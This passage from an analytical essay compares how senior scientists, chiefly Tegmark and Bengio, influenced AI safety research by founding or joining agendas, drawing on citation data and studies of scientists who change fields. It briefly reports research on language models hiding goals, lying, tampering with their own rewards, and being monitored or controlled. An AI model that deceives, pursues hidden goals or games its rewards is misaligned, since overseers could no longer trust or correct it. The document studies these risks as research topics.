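The most practical objection is that people can easily turn a predictor into an agent. They can ask which action would best achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues raised this in 2025 and proposed addressing it with guardrails, security and law. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. This limit is serious, because an honest and very capable predictor would be an excellent planner for anyone who removed its guardrail. But this limit doesn't defeat the proposal's main aim, which is to prevent a system from developing goals that nobody gave it.

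Another objection is that a network might develop hidden goals regardless of what its training rewards. It could give sensible explanations while slightly underestimating certain risks. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would either reveal its strategy in its explanations or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which is unlikely according to the theorem. The claim that such a pattern is unlikely is only as strong as the argument that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network could contain beliefs it cannot express in words, so their method only partly solves the problem of finding out what a model knows.

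A predictor that never acts may also struggle to learn what causes what. If people who take a drug live longer, the drug may work, or they may be richer. An experiment can separate the two explanations, but someone has to run it. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor can learn from records of other people's experiments, and that human researchers or separate software can run new ones. The 2025 paper adds that probabilistic predictions can help design experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent.

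This is convincing where people control the experiments. If a learned component chooses them, that component has a goal, even if only to reduce the Predictor's errors. The 2026 paper requires any such component to be rewarded for better predictions and never for effects on the world, but leaves the design of a full agent for later.

Finally, companies may prefer agents because agents can do more. The 2025 paper describes strong commercial and military pressure to build them. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get most of the benefits in a safer way. They also argue that separate software could search databases and use other tools for the Predictor.

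The guardrail is the stronger reply, because a company that chooses to use an agent could still add the Predictor as a check. However, a Predictor good enough to judge that agent's actions could be expensive. It would have to be trained from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people, and its training data would first have to be sorted into facts and claims. The paper argues that the Predictor could in principle match the predictive abilities of ordinary language models with the same data and computing power, but does not test this.

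### LawZero and the evidence so far

LawZero's main purpose is to develop Scientist AI. Bengio founded the organization within Mila, which remains its operating partner. He is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, which had about 30 employees in 2026.

The 2026 paper acknowledges support from the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the Canadian research organisations NSERC and CIFAR. It also lists ARIA, which funds the Safeguarded AI programme, and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The acknowledgement covers all the authors, so some of this money may have gone to people outside LawZero. Because the institute's support is a further link between the two founders' agendas, it is weak evidence of interest from people with no stake in either. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from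 the chip company NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

There is little experimental evidence. Of the three technical papers, only the 2024 paper tests part of the design, in the game with ten options. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It cites work by Tristan Deleu, Bengio and colleagues as an early implementation. They used GFlowNets to estimate the probabilities of different causal structures. LawZero's study of changes to activations used existing language models, so it doesn't test the Predictor.

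Bengio and colleagues propose several experiments. One would compare the Predictor's answers to questions that differ only in whether they are about a fact or somebody's claim. Others would check that its answers stay the same when the wording or language changes. Researchers could also train an existing language model further with the new objective and data, and see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. That would be a much cheaper first test than building a Predictor from scratch.

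Scientist AI has attracted collaborators from other institutions. Six of the 2026 paper's sixteen authors list no affiliation with LawZero, including researchers at Berkeley, Oxford and Charles University in Prague. But they are developing the proposal with its founder, and the paper cites no attempt by an independent group to build or test a Predictor.

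## Citations, careers and use by other groups

Eight papers allow a fairly direct comparison of the two paths. Four contribute to existing agendas: Gurnee and Tegmark's paper on place and time, Marks and Tegmark's on truth, the sparse-probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and the red-teaming paper by Lee, Bengio and others. The other four set out new ones: the 2016 assistance-game paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Provably safe systems* by Tegmark and Omohundro, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), and the 2025 paper on Scientist AI.

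### Problems with counting citations

This comparison relies on documented use of the eight papers and does not rank them by citations. A ranking would require counts for all eight from the same database on the same date, because databases cover different publications and recent papers gain citations quickly. Those counts were not available.

Career totals are easier to find, but they don't help. Rankless's *Max Tegmark* (2025), which draws on the open database OpenAlex, lists 222 papers and about 20,900 citations for Tegmark. It places 156 of the papers in astronomy and astrophysics, so the total mostly measures his earlier career.

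The papers' ages also make their citations hard to compare, since by October 2026 the assistance-game paper was more than ten years old and the Scientist AI paper was 20 months old. Citations per month would correct for this only in part, because hardly anyone was writing about AI safety in the assistance-game paper's early years. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, had 9 papers on AI safety in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025, according to a 2026 count. About nine in ten of the safety papers since 2019 in that count appeared in 2024 or later. Citations over the past year would therefore be a fairer measure than a lifetime average.

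Even a perfect count would mix several kinds of citation. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire cites Marks and Tegmark in *the world inside neural networks* as one of seven sources for the usual way to steer a model, which is to add the difference between the means of two sets of activations. Goodfire is trying to improve on this approach with its own method, which follows a curved path instead.

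*What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, avoided citations for similar reasons. The students mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers. They considered adding citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust for time in a field that moves fast and publishes much of its work as blog posts and preprints. They also thought citations were much harder to interpret than co-authorship.

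*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper listing research problems, had about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, according to a reader who commented on the study. Tegmark, Russell and Bengio did not write it, so it doesn't count for either side of this comparison, but it shows that a paper can attract many citations by proposing problems rather than reporting results on existing ones.

This is what people outside the original teams have done with each of the eight papers:

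| Paper | First posted | Main documented use by others |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | October 2023 | Repeated the experiment with the original data, added a control and proposed a theory of the result |
| Truth | October 2023 | Reused the data and the probe, and tested them on negation, on models' own answers and on lies |
| Red-teaming | 2024 | Built a more stable version of the method |
| Sparse probing | 2025 | Google DeepMind, where two of the authors worked, cited it when giving sparse autoencoders lower priority |
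| Assistance game | June 2016 | Criticised it, and worked out when a robot in such a game would obey |
| *Provably safe systems* | September 2023 | Criticised the general approach |
| Guaranteed safe AI | May 2024 | Criticised it, and built some components with ARIA's money |
| Scientist AI | February 2025 | No independent attempt to build or test it is on record |

Other researchers have mostly used the data and methods of papers by scientists who joined existing agendas, and have mostly argued about the papers that founded new ones. Such arguments are also a form of influence. Carey's objection to the assistance game, for example, changed what a careful reader can claim for it, though it didn't add anyone to the group trying to make assistance games work.

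### Tegmark's three papers in autumn 2023

The best comparison is between papers that share an author. Tegmark and Omohundro posted *Provably safe systems* on 5 September 2023. The place-and-time paper followed on 3 October and the truth paper on 10 October. If the joining papers have had more effect, neither Tegmark's reputation nor the papers' age can be the reason, because his reputation had not changed and all three have had practically the same time to find readers.

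The interpretability papers had more effect on research than *Provably safe systems*. At least six papers by other groups have tested or tried to explain the claim that language models represent truth along a line. One of them, by Azizian and colleagues at Apple, uses the phrase "geometry of truth" in its title to dispute it. Barenholtz repeated the place-and-time experiment almost exactly, and Feuerstein and colleagues reused part of its data. The clearest outside response to *Provably safe systems* is Dickson's criticism of guaranteed safe AI as a whole. Tegmark co-authored much of the experimental work that followed the paper, including DafnyBench and the vericoding benchmark.

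ARIA's programme grew out of Dalrymple's own ideas, so little of the credit for its funding, or for the teams that received it, belongs to *Provably safe systems*.

Public attention also differed. The place-and-time paper had 1.6 million views on X when Marcus objected to it in *muddles about models*, soon after the paper appeared. The phrase "literal world models", which Gurnee and Tegmark later withdrew, probably drew some of that attention. Social media views are a poor measure of scientific influence, but they help explain why critics responded so quickly.

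Tegmark had to recruit people to work on the agenda his paper founded. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, he called the idea "a radical approach to AI safety". His standard was that harm should be impossible under the laws of physics, not just unlikely. He ended by inviting interested listeners to talk to him about working together and said he was hiring. Neither of the probing papers required such an appeal, because many people already had the tools and a reason to use them.

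Either of the two remaining differences between the papers could explain the result. First, they are different kinds of paper, and an experiment is much easier to repeat than a research programme. Second, they belong to different fields. Interpretability became the largest area of safety research at the three conferences in 2023, when the two probing papers appeared, while formal proofs of AI safety had no comparable audience.

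Counting the outside groups that have used DafnyBench in work on AI safety could help separate the two explanations, since the benchmark is about formal verification but gives other people something to run. The rapid rise in scores on it is weaker evidence because it mainly reflects the progress of general-purpose language models, which would have happened whether or not anybody took up Tegmark's programme.

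### Correcting for the size of the field

Field size is the main distortion in any comparison between the two paths, because a paper in a large field has more potential readers. For the 2026 conference count, a language model sorted 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract, and classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Of these, 657 (28%) were on interpretability, the largest area, and 286 (12%) were on red-teaming. None of the 17 areas corresponds to assistance games, guaranteed safe AI or Scientist AI. The closest may be agent foundations, the theory of idealised agents, with 27 papers.

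The count understates the size of the founded agendas because it leaves out workshop papers, preprints and essays, where new agendas often begin. But the gap is too wide for a few dozen extra papers to close.

A simple way to correct for the size of a field is to divide a paper's citations by the number of papers that could have cited it. In a hypothetical year, interpretability researchers publish 600 papers, and 60 of them cite a paper that joined their agenda. Researchers on a new agenda publish 20 papers, and 10 of them cite the paper that founded the agenda. The joining paper has six times as many citations, but only 10% of the papers in its field cite it, compared with 50% for the founding paper.

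Part of that 50% comes from the founder's group citing its own work. Suppose the founder's group wrote 8 of the 20 papers, the joining paper's authors wrote 10 of the 600, and all of these cite their authors' earlier paper. Without them, the joining paper is cited by 50 of 590 papers, or 8.5%, and the founding paper by 2 of 12, or 17%. The founding paper still has the larger share, but only two outside papers cite it. If one more of the 12 did, its share would rise to 25%, so the corrected figure is very sensitive to chance.

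The correction also depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, estimates in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022. The conference count has only 114 for 2019 to 2022. ETO covers many more publications and defines the field much more broadly, to include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning.

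ETO found that the average safety article had received 33 citations, against 16 for the average article across all of AI. If that ratio still holds, each of the eight papers would look about twice as influential when compared with all AI articles as when compared with other safety articles. But seven of the eight appeared after the period ETO's data covers, and an average for such a broad field is a poor guide to citations in interpretability and an even worse one for Scientist AI.

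Dividing a paper's citations by the size of the field assumes that the paper did not affect that size. This is reasonable for the probing papers, because interpretability was already growing fast without Tegmark. It is unfair to a founder who persuades 200 people to take up a new subject, because the papers those people write enlarge the field and so lower the founder's score. Counting the people outside the founder's circle who now work on the agenda is more informative.

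### Who works on the founded agendas

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work on each agenda, counted as full-time staff, and lists names and recent publications. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used public information, so small differences mean nothing. These are the entries closest to the work compared here:

| Research agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Publications listed |
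|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 50–100 | 44 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | 5 |
| Assistance games | No estimate | 5 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |

The three founded agendas have 12 publications between them, about a quarter as many as sparse autoencoders alone. The joining papers do not account for this difference, because nearly all the people who reverse-engineer neural networks would have been doing so without Tegmark. A joiner's influence lies in what those people do differently because of the new result, which a count of staff cannot measure. For a founded agenda, the number of outside workers is a much better measure of influence.

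Guaranteed safe AI has the widest range, from 10 to 100 people. The review lists six individuals, all of whom co-wrote the 2024 paper, which has seventeen authors. It also lists several organisations, including ARIA, LawZero, the nonprofit Atlas Computing and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Some LawZero staff may therefore count towards both guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI.

Its five publications look a little more independent. Tegmark co-wrote the vericoding benchmark, and Tan Zhi-Xuan, another of the seventeen, co-wrote *SafePlanBench*, which applies the approach to language-model agents. The other three are an essay by Quinn Dougherty on formal methods, a report by Rajeev Alur and colleagues on an American workshop, and a set of tools for writing verified code. Dougherty and Alur did not co-write the 2024 paper. But an essay and a workshop report are modest evidence that people have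 taken up the work, and formal verification researchers held workshops long before anyone spoke of guaranteed safe AI.

For Scientist AI, the review lists only Bengio and Younesse Kaddar. One of the two publications listed is Bengio's own proposal. The other examines programs that automate scientific research, which are also called AI scientists but otherwise have little to do with Bengio's system. The estimate of 1 to 10 people is probably out of date, since LawZero had about 30 employees in 2026, but that growth was within Bengio's own organisation. According to the review, critiques of Scientist AI are hard to find. A proposal this ambitious would normally attract more objections if many researchers were considering working on it.

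Assistance games have the best record of the three agendas. The review names three people who wrote the original paper (Anca Dragan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Russell) and three who did not (Joar Skalse, Caspar Oesterheld and David Krueger). The publications include AssistanceZero, from Russell's group, and a paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues on games in which neither player can observe everything. Other researchers have also started to change the agenda. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, one of the listed papers, drops the inference at the centre of the 2016 game. The agenda therefore no longer depends on its founder's original idea, but reaching that point took about nine years, longer than guaranteed safe AI or Scientist AI has existed.

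The founders also support one another financially. Arb Research lists Tegmark's Future of Life Institute among the funders of both assistance games and Scientist AI. Only 8 of the conference papers acknowledge the institute's support, while 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The institute's grants therefore directly supported very little of the safety research at those conferences, though these counts don't measure the grants' effects on policy or on recipients' careers.

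### How much credit belongs to the senior scientist

The four joining papers have Gurnee, Marks, Kantamneni and Lee as first authors, not the established scientists. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work. Among the founding papers, Tegmark is first author on *Provably safe systems* and Bengio on the Scientist AI paper, while Hadfield-Menell and Dalrymple are first authors on the other two. A senior scientist who founds an agenda tends to do more of the writing, while a joining paper is more likely to be a junior researcher's project with a senior adviser.

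Gurnee was working on interpretability before he wrote the place-and-time paper with Tegmark. According to dblp, he posted *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* in May 2023 with Neel Nanda, Dimitris Bertsimas and three others. It trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time, to find which ones respond to a given property. The place-and-time paper also combined probes with a search for single neurons, so its techniques very probably came from Gurnee. Tegmark may have contributed the question, since space and time are natural subjects for a physicist, but the published record does not show who proposed it.

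Marks was a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University when he discussed the truth paper with the software company Arize. His dblp entry lists only one earlier paper, a survey with 31 co-authors on what can go wrong when people train language models with human feedback. He was therefore new to interpretability, and the collaboration with Tegmark may have mattered more to his direction than it did to Gurnee's.

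Comparing monthly citation counts for *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and the place-and-time paper would give a rough estimate of how much Tegmark's name adds. The two papers have the same first author, appeared within five months of each other and belong to the same field, but only the second has Tegmark as an author. The estimate would be rough because the second paper also had a much more striking result, maps of the world, which would attract readers regardless of who wrote it.

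The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with institutions. In the conference count, Bengio's former institute Mila is the lead organisation on 46 safety papers, second only to the MATS training programme with 48. The people who made the count acknowledge that they attributed papers to Mila more generously than to companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bengio helped build Mila, but many of its researchers choose their own problems, so its papers are not a measure of his influence.

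The senior scientists were still important. Tegmark gave several young researchers a place to do safety work at MIT when few university groups offered one, and his group published steadily. But if he had never joined the field, it would probably have reached results similar to those in his papers on existing agendas a little later. Other groups had already published smaller versions of the map experiment, and at least three had worked on detecting truth. The details of *Provably safe systems* would be harder to replace, but Dalrymple was independently developing a similar programme.

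### Where the researchers went

Junior researchers can carry an approach to other institutions, and this may be the most lasting effect of a joining project. Marks now leads a team at Anthropic that aims to oversee AI systems by looking for anything suspicious in how they reach their outputs, rather than by judging the outputs themselves, according to MATS's *Samuel Marks*. One of the team's problems is detecting when a language model is lying if this is hard to tell from the text alone, which was also the purpose of the truth paper.

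In 2024 Marks worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which uses sparse autoencoders to trace how features inside a model affect one another. dblp lists Eric Michaud of Tegmark's group among his co-authors, but not Tegmark. Another list of Marks's papers includes *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, also from 2024, on whether language models learn to tamper with their own rewards. By 2025, Arb Research was listing him as first author of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* and of a paper on AI agents that perform such audits. His team also uses methods that don't examine a model's internals, such as better ways of questioning it. A leading laboratory has therefore hired Marks and taken up the problem, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has adopted linear probes.

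Gurnee continued to publish with Tegmark, and in 2024 they and Vedang Lad posted *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, a study of whether language models process text in distinct stages. Other members of Tegmark's group moved towards new subjects while still working with him. ML Anthology lists *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark, on how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Arb Research names Engels and Baek among the main people in the closely related area of weak-to-strong generalisation. They were again joining an existing agenda, since other laboratories had already defined the problem.

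Chloe Loughridge moved away from the agenda that Tegmark founded. She was first author of DafnyBench in 2024 and of *Optimizing AI Agent Attacks With Synthetic Data* in 2025. Arb Research lists the second paper under AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Control relies on monitoring and adversarial tests rather than on proofs. Hers is only one case, but it shows that a founder can train good researchers and still lose them to a larger agenda.

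The pattern is similar for assistance games. Arb Research's review names Dragan, a co-author of the original paper, among Google DeepMind's safety researchers, and lists Emmons as first author of two DeepMind papers on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Laboratories evidently value people who have worked on assistance games. But Emmons's listed papers belong to an agenda that many groups share, and the review lists no paper on assistance games among DeepMind's main publications.

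The co-authorship study suggests that moves between institutions matter because the people who move link other researchers. The PhD students measured how often each researcher lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Fewer than 10% of the 1,815 researchers had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter on this measure. Most of them had moved in mid-career, rather than straight from a doctorate into a company or nonprofit.

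Such people connect groups that would otherwise have little contact, though the study doesn't measure whether ideas pass between those groups. Its 200 papers came from reading lists and searches for prominent researchers, which favours people who are already well connected. One commenter noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, so a broader sample could look quite different. The researchers who moved had changed employers, which is a smaller step than changing fields, as Tegmark did when he left cosmology.

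## Large studies of scientists who change fields

Tegmark, Russell and Bengio were already famous when they turned to AI safety. Plenty of other scientists have changed fields and had little impact, but hardly anyone writes about them, so a few famous cases can't show how such a move usually turns out. Databases of papers and citations give a better idea.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysed about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. They found that the further researchers move from their own recent work, the less likely the new work is to become highly cited. They call this the pivot penalty.

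### Measuring a pivot

Hill and colleagues count how often a new paper cites each journal, and do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years. If a is the list of counts for the new paper and b the list for the earlier ones, then

pivot = 1 − (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a·b multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

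Suppose, with invented figures, that a cosmologist writes two new papers with these references:

| Journal | Past three years | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Review D | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Astrophysical Journal | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| A machine-learning journal | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Here ‖b‖ is 50, and ‖a‖ is 5 for both papers, so the pivots are:

- Paper 1: 1 − (4 × 30 + 3 × 40) / (5 × 50) = 0.04
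- Paper 2: 1 − (3 × 30) / (5 × 50) = 0.64

A paper's pivot is the average of its authors' pivots. If the cosmologist wrote the second paper with someone who had cited only the machine-learning journal, that co-author's pivot would be 0.2, and the paper's would be 0.42.

In one real example from Hill and colleagues, someone who had worked on mathematical models of crime wrote about forecasting COVID-19, a pivot of 0.95. A virologist who already worked on a related coronavirus had a pivot of only 0.18. For patents, the measure uses technology codes instead of journals.

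### The size of the penalty

Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest pivots, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, a report on the study. The pattern was similar for patents.

Average citations fell too, from about 30% above the mean for the field and year to about 55% below it. Work far from a scientist's earlier research is also harder to publish. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all those with the smallest pivots became published articles within five years, compared with only two thirds of those with the largest.

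Few moves span the whole pivot scale. When researchers move from one of 22 broad fields to another, their average pivot rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate that this increase lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%.

People who make large moves may be weaker researchers to begin with, so the team also compared papers by the same person. For papers from 2010, going from the smallest possible pivot to the largest lowered the chance of a hit by 7.8 percentage points across all researchers, and by 5.3 points within the same researcher's work. About a third of the gap therefore comes from differences between people.

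### Experience, co-authors and money

Late-career entrants have long experience, which ought to help. Hill and colleagues fitted a line to the 2010 papers that allows the penalty to vary with the number of years since a researcher's first publication. They describe the variation as small, but it adds up over a career. These are the chances of a hit that their estimates imply:

| Years since first publication | Smallest pivot | Largest pivot |
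|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 13.3% | 3.7% |

Experienced researchers do better when they stay close to their earlier work. When they move furthest from it, the advantage disappears, and a researcher with thirty years of experience does no better than one with five.

Older researchers fare better in the comparisons within individuals. Among people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, the penalty was 3.1 points for those with at least ten years' experience and 5.0 points for those with three years or less. But the margins of error are wide enough that the two penalties could be equal. Neither calculation distinguishes Turing Award winners from other researchers who have been publishing for thirty years.

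Larger teams and teams with new co-authors wrote more hit papers, but the penalty appeared in every kind of team. Papers with large pivots were less likely to acknowledge a grant, presumably because funders pay for work that applicants already know how to do, but the penalty appeared whether or not a paper acknowledged one.

### Pushed by a retraction, pulled by a pandemic

Researchers may choose to change direction because their old work is going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked for people who had to move for a reason outside their control. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who relied on it lose part of the basis for their own research. The team compared about 165,000 scientists who had cited a paper before its retraction with a similar number who had cited other papers from the same journals and years.

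After the retraction, the first group's average pivot rose by 0.025 relative to the second group's, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among those who had cited the paper more than once, pivot rose by 0.037 and hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. These results are better evidence of cause and effect than the earlier comparisons, though a retraction might also lower the standing of everyone who worked on the subject.

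A smaller test suggests that this does happen. After a large project failed to replicate many psychology findings, researchers who had relied on those findings moved by only 0.014, but their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the move alone explained the loss, a pivot of 1 would lower the hit rate by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is imprecise, but relying on discredited work probably harmed these researchers in other ways too.

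The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel to AI safety, because it attracted people to an urgent new subject. The researchers compared 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million others from 2020. The papers were too recent to have many citations, so they scored each one by how often its journal had published highly cited papers. COVID-19 papers scored higher on average, but scores still fell the further scientists moved from their earlier work. In most fields, the scientists who wrote COVID-19 papers were older and had stronger records than those who didn't.

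Larger pivots went with lower scores in only 59.5% of fields for papers on COVID-19, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers from 2020. Some fields had few COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise. Outsiders may also have less to catch up on when a subject is new to everyone.

### Criticisms of the study

The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, organised one evaluation of the working paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised the paper's data and broad scope but thought it explored the benefits of pivoting too little and should have measured pivots by fields instead of journals. The evaluator was also concerned that rewards might arrive later and that journals' preferences might have changed.

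The Nature version addresses two of these reasonably well. The penalty is similar whether one counts citations over two, five or ten years, and it remains when the references are sorted into 154 fields. Ten years may still be too short to judge a founding paper, since researchers took about nine years to move assistance games beyond their founders' original idea.

To account for journals' preferences, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal. The penalty shrank by about a quarter, so the choice of journal explains some of it but not most. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* also found no general prejudice among reviewers and journals against work that crosses disciplines, only modest associations in both directions.

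The concern about benefits is the most serious for anyone using these figures as career advice. The study scores each paper by comparing it with the author's work from the previous three years. Once a scientist has worked in a new field for a few years, new papers there count as small pivots again, and any success they have counts in favour of staying put. The figures therefore measure the initial disadvantage of entering a field and leave out most of the later benefits of a successful move.

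Individual pivot scores in machine learning are also unreliable. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and the databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. Someone who cited papers from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS and now cites papers from the 2023 meeting appears to have pivoted, even if the subject is the same. Of 153 fields, ten showed no penalty, and the three largest of those were small branches of computing, although the larger branches do show it.

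### Evidence in favour of moving

Other large studies have results more favorable to changing topics, partly because they measure a different outcome. Yang (2025) studied 1.4 million scientists and 27.6 million papers from 1950 to 2020. According to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature survey, Yang found that papers were 39% more likely to be disruptive when topic switching was one standard deviation higher. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it was based on.

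This is compatible with the pivot penalty. The same survey describes research showing that highly disruptive papers increasingly fail to attract many citations, so a scientist who changes topic could become both more disruptive and less cited. Switching also includes moves between neighbouring topics, which are shorter than a physicist's move into AI.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) has the most relevant result for late careers. The most productive scientists switched topics less than average in their first twelve years and more than average after that. Productivity here means the number of papers, not their quality. An Zeng, who worked on the study, has also found that scientists with a narrow agenda tend to receive more citations. In Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*, he warns that nobody knows the mechanism. Scientists may move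 because they already have an exciting idea for another field, or they may move first and then look for one.

In *Specialization vs. Diversification* (2026), Dellas, García and colleagues studied about 60,000 economists and found that those with more varied research had more publications and citations and were less likely to give up research. This was true of both senior and junior economists, and new co-authors made varied research considerably easier. But an economist who works on several subjects at once hasn't left the old one, and can return to it if the new one fails.

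Feng Shi and James Evans (2023) studied outsiders more directly in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact and emerge with scientific outsiders from distant disciplines*. They used tens of millions of papers and patents to model which ideas and which cited journals normally appear together. Work with combinations that were unlikely under the model was more often among the 10% most cited. Such work most often came from scientists in one field who solved a problem for readers in a distant one.

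This finding can be consistent with the pivot penalty because the two studies start from different groups. Shi and Evans started with surprising papers and looked at who wrote them, while Hill and colleagues started with everyone who moved, including the many whose papers had little impact. The pivot measure also depends on what researchers cite, not where they publish, so a scientist who takes a familiar method to a new audience and keeps citing the literature behind it may have a fairly small pivot.

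Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots contain more unusual combinations than other papers but tend to lack a basis in conventional combinations. Highly cited papers usually have both. Dashun Wang, who helped lead the study, therefore advises people who change fields to anchor their work in the conventions of either the old field or the new one.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined 49 million works from 1960 to 2024 and found that works with more unusual combinations of ideas tended to be less disruptive. This held across fields and team sizes, and between versions of the same paper. Combining distant ideas may therefore attract citations without starting a new direction or leading researchers to abandon the older work.

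### Leading scientists and their fields

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose leading scientists did not die. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area and other people published more. Many of these other people came from outside the area. They drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

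The newcomers did not choose when the stars died, so the study is good evidence that a living star discourages outsiders. This could favor founding a new agenda, where there is no established leader to defer to. But Tegmark and Bengio seem more like the stars than typical outsiders, and a founder's prominence may put off people who would take the agenda in another direction. The fall in collaborators' output is also a warning for an agenda like Scientist AI, since nearly everyone working on it works with its founder.

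Experience may affect starting a new direction differently from making it last. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* describes a study of more than 12 million scientists between 1960 and 2020 that separated new combinations of existing ideas from work that changes a field's direction. As scientists aged, they produced more new combinations and less work that changed their field's direction, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. Their references also grew older, by about a month for every year of their career.

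A Chinese team reached a more encouraging result in October 2026. They studied whether disruptive work stays influential by following 206,000 scientists, according to ERR Novaator's *Kogenud teadlaste avastused jäävad ajale harvem jalgu*, a report from Estonia's public broadcaster. Older scientists wrote disruptive papers less often, but the chance of a lasting breakthrough rose over a career in physics, biology, chemistry, medicine and sociology, and fell in mathematics and computer science.

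The researchers think that scientists' standing in their field explains part of the rise. When two papers were equally disruptive, the one by the older scientist later received more citations, more discussion on social media and more large grants. If so, being well known helps a founder, whether or not the proposal is better. The study followed careers in general, not changes of field, so it is unclear which pattern would apply to a physicist who moves into computing.

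### Applying the averages to the two paths

These studies measure how far scientists move from their own earlier work, not whether they found a research agenda or join an existing one. A scientist can do either at any distance from that work, so any conclusion about founding compared with joining is an inference.

Bengio's Scientist AI began a new agenda and his group's red-teaming experiments joined an existing one, but both drew on his earlier research, so both were probably modest pivots. The red-teaming work also fits the pattern that Shi and Evans describe, in which people from one area solve a problem for another.

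Tegmark moved much further, from cosmology to neural networks, so the averages would predict a larger penalty for him. But he had been publishing on neural networks since 2016. The main version of Hill and colleagues' study measures pivots against the previous three years of work. By that measure, his probing papers of October 2023 would probably have much smaller pivots than his first papers on neural networks, though their pivots would be large when measured against his whole career. *Provably safe systems* may have been the larger pivot that autumn, since it relied on formal verification and secure hardware. That would fit its smaller effect on research, but a single pair of moves proves nothing, and nobody appears to have calculated the pivots.

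The averages do give some support to joining an existing agenda through collaborators. A newcomer lacks knowledge that specialists take for granted, and an established agenda has specialists to write papers with. In *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics*, Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2022) found this tendency across many careers. Wang also recommends pairing people who change fields with established scholars in the new field.

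*The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot*, in Physics Today, describes the particle physicist Larry Abbott's move into neuroscience, where he had no students or grants and nobody knew him. The neuroscientist Eve Marder mentored him, and publishing with her gave him legitimacy among her colleagues. Gurnee, who already worked on interpretability, may have helped Tegmark in a similar way, although Tegmark needed help with the subject more than with recognition.

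Scientists who found new agendas can also have expert co-authors. Guaranteed safe AI, for example, had several from formal verification. Expert co-authors aren't always necessary either, since Marks was new to interpretability when he and Tegmark wrote the paper on truth. Their help seems to raise the chance of success without cancelling the penalty for a long move, because Hill and colleagues also found that penalty in teams with new co-authors.

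Averages are least informative about the most prominent scientists, since almost nobody in these databases has Bengio's reputation or Tegmark's access to money. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (2024), a study of 320,564 scientists with at least 25 years of publishing, found that half of the most productive tenth stayed in that group as their careers went on, and that past membership in the group was the best predictor of later membership. A famous scientist's own record may therefore be a better guide than the average for everyone who changes fields. But the study measured output, mostly by people who had no reason to start again in another field, and a physicist who moves into AI may keep publishing many papers without producing ones that AI researchers need.
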